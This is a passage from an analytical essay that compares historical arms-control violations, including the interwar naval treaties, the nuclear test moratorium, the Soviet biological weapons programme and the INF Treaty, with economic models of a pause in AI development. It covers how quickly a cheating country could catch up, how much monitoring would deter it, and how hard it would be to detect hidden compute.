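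Aid achieved more than these negotiations. The United States and the European Union paid to convert former Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture facilities to civilian work, and the projects gave foreign scientists enough access to see what the laboratories were doing. Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons knowledge or material from the programme reached other countries. The violator received money for part of its violation, but the aid brought openness that years of protest had not.

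Governments later spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added verification to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and it was never adopted.

### What is still unknown about Russia's military sites

Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence what Russia's three main military biological institutes have done since 1992. The U.S. State Department (2025) states in its annual report on compliance with arms control agreements that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention. It says that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia, and that Russia can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. This finding is firmer than the report's findings on China and Iran, whose activities the department says raise concerns about compliance.

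The published evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The U.S. State Department points to costly renovations, continuing in 2024, at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once developed viruses as weapons. It also notes that Russia has never declared its military biological sites in the annual information exchanges between parties to the convention, has given no proof that it ended key parts of the Soviet programme, and has made it a crime to disclose information about that programme. All of this is consistent with a secret weapons effort, but also with a government modernising defensive laboratories and hiding an embarrassing past. The American government may have better evidence that it has not released.

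Independent specialists have been more cautious. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether the closed institutes continued an offensive programme, or how large it might be. In 2016 Zilinskas thought that parts of the Soviet programme survived and could become the basis for a new one. He assumed that the military still held the old collections of microbes and the instructions for making weapons from them. Both were troubled by a February 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the arms of the future, and by his defence minister's promise the next month to carry out the article's plans. It is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the convention would allow, but Putin's brief mention of such weapons is weak evidence of a working programme.

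If the American finding is right, some of what the Soviet Union gained from its violation has outlasted the country by more than thirty years. The United States still has no inspectors at the sites and held no talks with Russia about them in 2024. Its most recent penalties at the time of the report were the sanctions it imposed in May 2024 on Russian government bodies and companies linked to chemical and biological weapons.

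## What comparisons across agreements show

Violations of arms agreements have rarely changed the balance of power suddenly, according to the broadest study of the agreements made between the world wars. Scholars disagree more about whether agreements make voters and legislators in the states that comply less willing to pay for defence, and so weaken those states.

### Agreements between the world wars

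Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi wrote that study in 1968 for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Besides the naval treaties, it covers the armistices of 1918, the peace treaties that disarmed Germany and its allies, and agreements to keep forces out of places such as Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands. It also covers two protocols that Turkey signed with Greece and the Soviet Union. These only required six months' notice before a party ordered or laid down a new warship, and set no limits on fleets.

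Burns and Urquidi found that states mostly kept the agreements they had negotiated and broke the ones victors had imposed on them. They found the most known violations in the treaties with the most elaborate inspections, but blamed this on how the treaties were made, not on the inspections.

Burns and Urquidi's evidence cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the imposed treaties were also the ones with inspectors, and inspectors find violations. The naval treaties had no inspectors, and Burns and Urquidi overlooked Japan's and Italy's excess cruiser tonnage. Their study therefore understates violations of negotiated agreements. Imposed treaties were probably still violated more, since Germany evaded the Versailles limits on both troops and weapons, but the difference is smaller than the study suggests.

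The finding about the balance of power is more robust, because the overweight cruisers that the study missed did not upset the balance either. Allied inspectors and attachés had measured Germany's evasions very accurately, and as late as 1930 these evasions hardly threatened the former Allies. But Germany rearmed openly in the mid-1930s and overturned the balance within a few years. It built partly on latent capacity that the treaty had legally left it, in the form of trained soldiers. Britain had insisted that Germany have a small professional army instead of conscripts, and later complained that this army had become the core of Hitler's.

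Exaggerated suspicions also did harm. French intelligence consistently overestimated how much Germany was cheating, which made France less willing to revise the treaty and increased hostility between the two countries.

### The sceptics' case

Commentators have drawn very different lessons from the naval treaties over time, as the historian Ernest May describes in his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994). In the 1920s, they saw the conference as an example of bold risk-taking for peace. By the late 1930s, they saw it as an example of wishful thinking. In the early Cold War, opponents of international control of nuclear weapons cited it to show the need for strict enforcement.

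Robin Ranger's sceptical 1987 paper, *The Naval Arms Control Record, 1919–1939: Axis Violations Versus Democratic Compliance Policy Failures*, argues that Germany, Italy and Japan cheated and that the democracies failed to respond. The ships' true weights are good evidence of the cheating, and Britain's reluctance to challenge false figures is good evidence of the failure to respond. But this evidence does not show how much the violators gained.

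*Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (Kaufman, 1990) examined American policy at the naval conferences of 1921–22, 1930 and 1935–36. May groups Kaufman with political scientists who drew two warnings from this history for dealing with the Soviet Union. They argued that governments should not sign agreements that the public may stop supporting, and should not assume that public opinion restrains the other side as it restrains them. Japan illustrates the second warning, since its militarists turned the public against naval limits while American and British voters still favoured them.

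Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that states likely to fight each other cannot agree on limits that matter, while states that can agree have little need for limits. If he is right, an agreement has little effect on who leads after it fails, because the rivalry would have produced much the same result without it.

The Washington conference is a difficult case for Gray because Britain, the United States and Japan stopped a building race already under way. In the 1994 collection, John Maurer argues that their agreement was far from inevitable. Britain had failed twice in 1919 to get a naval agreement with the United States, and Japan nearly upset the 1921 proposal by insisting on keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*. Gray could reply that Britain and the United States were unlikely to fight, and that the limits on Japan failed once its ambitions in China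 made war more likely. But his argument is hard to test if every lasting agreement counts as proof that the parties did not need one.

Costlow (2022), a more recent sceptic, makes claims that are easier to check. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* argues that agreements tend to move competition into weapons they do not cover and can discourage decisions that deterrence requires. The first claim fits the 1920s, when navies that could not build battleships built large cruisers instead. Costlow also stresses that both a state's existing weapons and its capacity to produce more matter. In the Pacific, that capacity favoured the United States, which had stayed within the limits.

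### Whether agreements lull democracies

The sceptics' most important claim is that agreements lull democracies by making voters feel safe, so that the government builds less than the limit allows and reacts slowly when the agreement fails. Sean Lynn-Jones examined this idea in *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), edited by Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass. He also considered whether agreements instead stimulate military spending, for instance because legislators demand new weapons in return for approving a treaty. In its review of the book, the Los Angeles Times (1987) called the record of arms control dismal, but added that the Harvard group behind the book still wanted to continue, and that most past agreements with Moscow had reduced uncertainty and made the competition more predictable.

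There is some evidence of lulling in the 1930s. Burns and Urquidi, who generally defend the interwar agreements, write that American public opinion encouraged leaders to ignore how far the fleet had fallen below the treaty limits. It also made rearmament difficult even after there was no prospect of a new treaty, so the American government could not credibly threaten Japan with a building race at the London talks of 1935–36. The introduction to Goldstein and Maurer's collection blames the treaties directly for slow British and American rearmament.

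In the same collection, Thomas Buckley argues that American governments preferred to use the money for other things. The navy's budget stayed at about $350 million a year in the 1920s. Buckley thinks the country could have afforded at least $100 million more, an increase of almost 30 per cent. Americans had spent about $3 billion a year on alcohol before prohibition. But three administrations in a row chose to pay off debt and lower taxes, since there was no serious threat of war.

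The timing mostly supports Buckley. If the treaties had held Congress back, it should have acted quickly once they were ending. But Arms Control Wonk notes that the United States reacted sluggishly to Japan's notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and Congress did not authorise a fleet above the old limits until 1938. The cruisers of the late 1920s fit the lulling argument better. When a conference at Geneva failed in 1927, President Coolidge asked for 15 heavy cruisers, and Congress authorised 15 cruisers in 1929. Buckley calls this an angry response to the failure. If the conference had succeeded, Congress might well not have authorised those ships.

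The treaty may also have left the United States with fewer battleships in the early 1920s, since President Harding was ready to build if the Washington talks failed. Maurer estimates that after another year of work, five of the battleships and two of the battlecruisers under construction would probably have been more than half finished, and so harder to scrap. Buckley doubts that Congress or the public wanted to continue the programme. Even if the treaty did limit the battle fleet at first, domestic politics explains most of the later shortage of other ships.

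Budgets leave out some of the costs of restraint. Buckley points out that historians have not counted what it cost to close shipyards, lose skilled workers, and later reopen the yards and train new staff. Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, worried in 1921 that idle yards would lose the ability to build large warships. If he was right, the limit reduced the shipbuilding capacity that Britain would need once the limit ended.

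Limits on nuclear testing had both lulling and stimulating effects on the United States. American officials neglected the Pacific test site during the moratorium, but the safeguards of 1963 committed the government to a vigorous programme of underground tests.

### Why some agreements last

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, asked when nuclear rivals manage to cooperate at all. His study for CNA, an American research organisation, began with every significant American attempt to cooperate with a great-power rival on nuclear security. From these he chose three early Cold War cases with different outcomes:

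- Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955, which would have let American and Soviet aircraft fly over each other's territory, and which the Soviet Union rejected within two weeks
- the test moratorium of 1958–61
- an understanding of 1964–66 that kept West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side thinks the other will gain more from it, leaders care about results years away, and cheating is hard to hide. The moratorium was weak on all three. The two governments were unsure how to verify a permanent ban, faced pressure at home to resume tests, and kept trying to embarrass each other in public. He recommends inspections that catch cheating in time without becoming a way to gather intelligence, much as Coe and Vaynman's model implies.

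He chose cases that let him compare success with failure, which he could not have done by studying violations alone. But he counts an agreement as a success if the parties reach it and keep it, so his results are of little help in determining who gained when one broke down.

In *Sunken Treaties*, the political scientist Emily Goldman adds another possible reason why agreements fail. She distinguishes arms limits that come with a settlement of political disputes from purely technical ones. The Washington naval treaty came with agreements about China and the Pacific, and Britain gave up its alliance with Japan. Buckley argues that the later naval conferences concentrated on ratios and neglected the political disputes that had caused the shipbuilding. By 1936 Japan could leave the naval limits without giving up any political settlement it still valued.

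### The three cases side by side

In the table, "firm" marks entries that rest on documented dates or counts. The others are estimates or judgements.

| | Naval treaties | Test moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | Japan, which left lawfully at the end of 1936 (firm) | Soviet Union, on 1 September 1961 (firm) | Soviet Union, in violation from March 1975 (firm) |
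| Head start | 16 months until Congress exceeded the old totals, and 42 until it authorised a fleet Japan could not match (firm) | 2 weeks to the first American underground test, almost 8 months to the first atmospheric one (firm) | About 18 years, from the decision to expand in 1971 to the first defection in 1989 |
| Lead at its peak | Never ahead overall, but perhaps 6 to 11 percentage points above the treaty ratio in late 1941 | 49 more tests than the United States in 1961 (firm), and an unknown lead in knowledge | About 13 tested agents, against none |
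| Time until it closed | About 2 years after the peak, on the Japanese navy's forecast | During 1963 for tests since the moratorium (firm), disputed for weapon effects | The United States never tried to match it, and Soviet destruction of stocks began in late 1989 |
| Use made of it | Two new carriers joined the attack on Pearl Harbor (firm) | Pressure over Berlin, which won no concession | None known |
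| Cost to the side that moved first | A greater risk of the war it lost | Foreign anger, and 96 American tests in 1962 (firm) | Deaths at Sverdlovsk, and scarce scientists and money |
| Cost to the compliant states | Heavier losses early in the Pacific War | Rushed tests that lost data | Poor protection against an attack that never came |

The Soviet Union had the longest head start, but its lead was the hardest to use because it had to keep its biological weapons secret. Only Japan used its gain in battle, and that gain was modest and brief. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and Japan differed in other ways, most obviously in deciding to go to war.

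The speed of a compliant state's response depended partly on whether it wanted the weapon. The United States resumed nuclear tests quickly, was slow to build ships and never rebuilt its biological weapons. The most reliable entries in the table are dates and counts of tests, which are the least useful for judging how much a lead was worth.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 offers a brief check on these findings. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and in 2017 American officials said Russia had begun to deploy it. Russia denied that the missile had a forbidden range. The United States then gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

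The United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended, but the US Army received its first battery of launchers for such missiles only at the end of 2022. If the American accusation that Russia had already deployed a banned missile was correct, Russia had a deployed weapon for more than five years before the United States had an equivalent. As in 1961, when the moratorium on nuclear testing ended, the United States tested quickly but took much longer to gain a useful capability.

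Russia's lead mattered less than those years suggest, because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft. American forces could already reach many of the same targets with these missiles, so a quick response was less urgent. The response also took less time because the army's new launchers fire missiles that the navy already used.

### Which cases get studied

Agreements that fail attract more attention than agreements that work. Burns and Urquidi mention the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, and a 1902 naval agreement between Argentina and Chile. Few debates about cheating refer to either. The protocol between Turkey and Greece also kept working after the Washington system had collapsed. A list of mostly broken treaties exaggerates how often limits fail and cannot show what the parties gained from the limits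 that held.

Some authors have tried to widen the evidence. *Naval Arms Control* (Lacy 1990) traces more than 150 years of naval negotiations, and Goldman criticises arms control theory for focusing almost exclusively on the superpowers. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a broader range of cases shows governments can reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. It also questions the assumption that governments must resolve past cheating before they can cooperate again. Western governments went on signing arms agreements with Gorbachev after Pasechnik's defection, which supports that doubt.

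The average gain from leaving may also be higher among broken agreements than it would be for a state chosen at random. If McDonnell is right that cooperation lasts when neither side expects the other to gain more, then many of these agreements failed because a government thought it could do better without them. But governments can misjudge their prospects, and both Japan and the Soviet Union seem to have expected more from leaving than they got.

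Every comparison leaves out undetected violations, and historians count the states responsible as having complied. The German navy's files on its battleships, for example, became public because Germany lost the war. A violation that won a battle or forced a concession would probably have become known, so in the missing cases the violator probably gained little or never used what it gained. Some of these violations may still have been large, since the Soviet biological programme stayed mostly hidden until an insider defected.

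## What models of an AI pause say about who leads when it is broken

In a recent model of a pause in AI development, a weaker country that cheats passes the leader's frozen systems after a year, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first. This result depends on the weaker country having little research capacity of its own. With a few times more computing power, a weaker country that cheated undetected could reach that stage first, and so could a leader that cheated.

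The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop making their AI systems more capable. They pause when the leader's AI can do all the work of machine learning engineers. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Either country may secretly continue development during the pause, and the other can restart if it finds out in time.

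### How a follower catches up

In the simple catch-up model, each side builds at its own constant rate, but an AI developer that is behind can also learn from the leader. It can read published research, steal secrets, or train its models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). Gan groups these together as diffusion. The follower advances by its own research at speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month, so its total speed is a + δG.

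The raw lead is the number of months of progress separating the two countries. If the follower has kept pace with the leader, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or G/(a + δG).

If the leader halts, the follower at first closes the gap at that same speed. But as the gap shrinks, there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower slows down until only its own research remains. Catching up therefore takes longer than the raw lead. The gap falls at a rate of a + δG, and solving that equation for the moment when it reaches zero gives

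catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, which is 1 without diffusion and rises with u. The table applies this formula to a raw lead of seven months.

| u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time divided by raw lead | Catch-up time (months) |
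|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.39 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.01 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.56 | 17.9 |

With u = 4, the follower closes the first half of the gap in about four and a half months and takes more than nine months to close the second half. If the raw lead is the same, a country that relies more on copying takes longer to overtake a leader that stops.

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead permanently if it still advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. In Gan's main example, the leader can do this by spending about 0.86 per cent of its compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) on making models more capable. If it spends 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues, though less formally,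 that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less to follow.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Gan's main example uses a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The catch-up time is therefore a judgement used as an input to the model, so the model cannot confirm it.

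The share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion is even less certain, because nobody has measured it directly. Gan works backwards from the two figures and gets 81 per cent at the start of the pause. A simpler calculation, which assumes constant research speed and a 12-month catch-up time, gives 94 per cent if the raw lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

The raw lead is easier to estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent figure of six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies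 face export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

These figures measure the backward gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) also estimates the forward gap, which is how long China will take to match the best American model. In July 2026 the backward gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, or 6.1 on the long-term trend, while the central estimates of the forward gap ranged from about 8.6 to 11 months. The forward gap is closer to what Gan means by catch-up time. But the estimates extend a trend from years when American companies kept releasing better models for Chinese companies to learn from, so they may be too low if the leader has stopped.

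The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. When scaling01 used an index that gives more weight to everyday tasks, the backward gap was less than two months. Test scores alone can suggest near parity even when one country is months behind, because a small difference in score can take months to close. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models.

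ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not have followed American work. This suggests that diffusion is important, but it does not give Gan's diffusion share, because the estimate is about where China would be today without American models to learn from, not how long China would take to catch a leader that had stopped.

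### Why the response window shrinks

The nuclear test moratorium left the United States less ready to resume atmospheric tests. An AI pause could have the opposite effect, because companies could keep installing chips for their customers. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it to improve models. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

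While both countries comply, the gap between them stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to close it with. If it starts on the first day of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader's time to respond shrinks along with the catch-up time, even though its visible lead has not changed, and this is the clock that the paper's title refers to.

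An inspection system that works at the start of a pause can therefore become too slow. Suppose the two countries design it to expose cheating within a year of its start. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met their target, but by then the follower has been ahead for more than a month.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan asks when both countries would agree to a pause and then keep to it. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the risk of an AI catastrophe, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. Gan chose them for illustration and writes that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence.

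A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race, with a payoff of 1.0. At these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent. If inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month and the response window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence then requires

m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring also costs money, and Gan sets the cost at 27m, where m is the rate of findings a month. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

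| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. Until then, both countries do better under an agreement with enough monitoring to deter cheating than they would by racing. By month 24, such an agreement gives them a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 they would get from racing, so they would rather abandon it. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because a country that expects the other to race will also want to race.

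This date, month 18.9, is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to at least month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, and also if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, moves it to month 25.5 because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

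The standard of deterrence is also low, since a breakout with a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of a successful breakout would need about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for in the example.

The response also has to be credible, as Iklé insisted. In the main example, a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader still prefers racing to waiting while the follower pulls ahead. But in the AI Futures scenario, which supplies other parts of the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to restart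 becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

### Who finishes first if the follower cheats

If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end, the follower catches up after 12 months and goes ahead. But the leader then restarts and reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

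Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. The leader's research capacity has meanwhile grown eightfold, so after the restart the leader makes as much progress in 3.6 months as it would have made in 18 months before the pause. AI Futures Project similarly warns that unused compute could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement ends.

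Gan's equations also imply that the follower holds the lead for almost 26 months but does not finish first. At month 36 it is about a fifth of the way along the capability scale, and the leader passes it roughly two months after restarting. Left to itself, the follower would reach the final milestone at about month 48.

Whether those 26 months count as a gain depends on what the follower can do with them. For longer than that, the Soviet Union had biological weapons that the United States lacked, and it got no known benefit from them. More capable AI might be easier to use in secret, for instance to help design weapons or break into computer networks, but the model does not cover this. It assumes that the leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken, and the date of month 18.9 depends on that assumption. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this example gains nothing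 decisive by cheating.

### A stronger follower

The leader's recovery depends on the follower being weak. In the main example, the follower does only as much research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. Gan also examines followers that start six months behind but do more of their own research.

| Follower's research speed as a share of the leader's, at the same level and date | Diffusion's share of its initial progress | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Cooperation possible until |
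|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 | never |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would become possible, but by the same formulas it would last only about five months.

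Such a follower would also reach the final milestone first. If it cheated from the start of a 36-month pause and went undetected, it would get there in about 20 months.

China has less compute than the United States, but it may be stronger than the follower in the main example. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. In Gan's model, a sixteenth of the compute supports a quarter of the research speed, close to the 27 per cent case in the table. In the 27 per cent case, a follower that cheated undetected for the whole 36 months would reach the final milestone at about month 37, roughly two and a half months before the leader. The result in the main example is therefore fragile, at least if the leader does nothing for three years.

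National totals are only a rough guide to who would win, because no single project uses all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's earlier post *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek's, a leading Chinese company, at barely 1 per cent. It argued that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States. A government running a secret national programme would have an obvious reason to concentrate its compute.

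Gan's follower cheats at full speed, with all the compute it would normally use for research. If inspectors were watching the large data centres, a real violator might have to rely on a much smaller stock of hidden chips. It would then take longer to catch up, as long as the inspectors had found most of the chips.

### If the leader cheats

The leading country could cheat on an AI pause, though debate often centres on whether China would. A leader that secretly continued at full speed from the start of a 36-month pause would reach the final milestone in 18 months. If it waited until month 24, the growth in compute would let it finish in about six and a half months. In both cases it would win outright unless the follower found out and could do something about it.

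The analysis is weaker on the follower's ability to respond. The model calculates how long the leader has to respond to a cheating follower, but its main example assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a cheating leader, however much compute has grown. In another version Gan tests, the leader gains a decisive advantage once it has made progress that would have taken 12 months at the start. The follower's time to respond then falls to 7.0 months after a year and 3.9 after two. Fear of a cheating leader ends cooperation at month 12.4, before fear of a cheating follower would. If the leader's advantage becomes decisive only when it reaches the final milestone, cooperation still ends at month 18.9.

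The main example also assumes that a follower that catches the leader in time gets an equal share of control in the race that follows. This looks generous for a country that is six months behind and does its own research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. If the leader can expect 55 per cent of control, cooperation ends at month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it ends at month 2.9. The follower then expects less from honest cooperation, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. A large lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating but may also make the follower less interested in an agreement.

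### What the model leaves out

Gan's paper is a single-author working paper, and other researchers may not have checked it yet. Gan used an AI model, Claude, to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked the output. The formula for catch-up time is easy to verify by hand. The paper's figures for the month when cooperation ends are much less reliable, because they depend on invented payoffs and on AI Futures Project's estimates.

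Doubling the time a full-speed leader would need to reach the final milestone, from 18 months to 36, moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Compute growth, which the model takes as given, matters much more. If companies bought fewer chips because they could no longer train better models, the response window would shrink more slowly.

Inspectors in the model also never raise false alarms, and both governments believe whatever they report. In practice, ambiguous evidence, like that from Sverdlovsk, could delay a response, and a false suspicion could provoke one. The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk of inspections, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. Adding either problem to the model would probably make agreements harder to reach and keep.

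*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes other ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It does not estimate how long a pause would last, but it suggests that growing compute is only part of the problem. States could smuggle chips, stockpile them before an agreement or keep them in military data centres closed to inspectors. Researchers could also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that past improvements have cut the compute required by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

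If a pause failed to stop such research, cooperation in Gan's model would end considerably sooner, even at the lowest of these estimates. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, and a threefold gain in efficiency would make that equivalent to twelvefold growth. This is closer to the sixteenfold growth in the case where compute doubles every three months and cooperation ends at month 10.9.

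## How far the historical results carry over to limits on AI

No international limit on the computing power used for AI is in force. If governments agreed on one and it failed, the effects would probably appear faster than in any of the three historical cases, because chips are much quicker to redirect than shipyards. That speed would help both a state that broke the limit and a state that responded. The historical cases are least informative about whether a state can use a lead it has to keep secret and whether a small lead grows by itself, and these two questions could matter most for AI.

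### Talks between the United States and China

At a September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He noted that China trails the United States closely enough to believe it can catch up.

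After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is therefore even looser than the test moratorium, which rested on published statements. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump also said he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms, but in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

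Britain hopes the G20 countries will agree on an AI safety pact in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Few people know what form it would take, and the American government is resisting international regulation.

### How visible the limited activity is

Large data centres resemble capital ships in that they are expensive and foreign governments can count them. Their construction may even be easier to control, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, while every major naval power had its own shipyards.

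In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements to see where enforcement would fail first. They divide enforcement into stopping misuse in monitored data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain workable, since inspectors can cut a building's power and only a few companies make the chips. Hidden chips become harder to find as the sites holding them get smaller.

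Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the analysis assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

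How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit on training runs. The strictest of the eight proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while two others set the limit at 10²⁷. The table gives estimates of how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming that one H100 chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity.

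| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | How easy the site is to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | about 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 4 weeks | about 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

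A site the size of a shipping container could break the stricter limit in less than ten months. This helps to explain why Scher and colleagues want to monitor every group of more than 16 H100s, since 16 would take about five years to break it. But breaking the limit might not give the violator a lead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as their limit allows, so a small violation would not produce anything new unless training methods had improved. To train a much larger model within a year, a violator would need about 100,000 hidden chips.

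Anyone who saw a battleship could count its guns, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need access to the building or the chips, and governments between the wars resisted much less intrusive inspections.

Research on better algorithms is more like the Soviet biological programme, because it needs few people and is easy to disguise as permitted work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do in less than 11 months what would now take them eight years. The proposal would therefore restrict research as well as computing power, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. It assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands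 of people have the necessary skills.

The Soviet programme suggests that this kind of checking could fail for years, since most of the staff at its virus institute did not know what the work was for. But an AI discovery might be harder to keep secret, because a researcher could take the main idea abroad without carrying anything.

### How fast latent capacity converts

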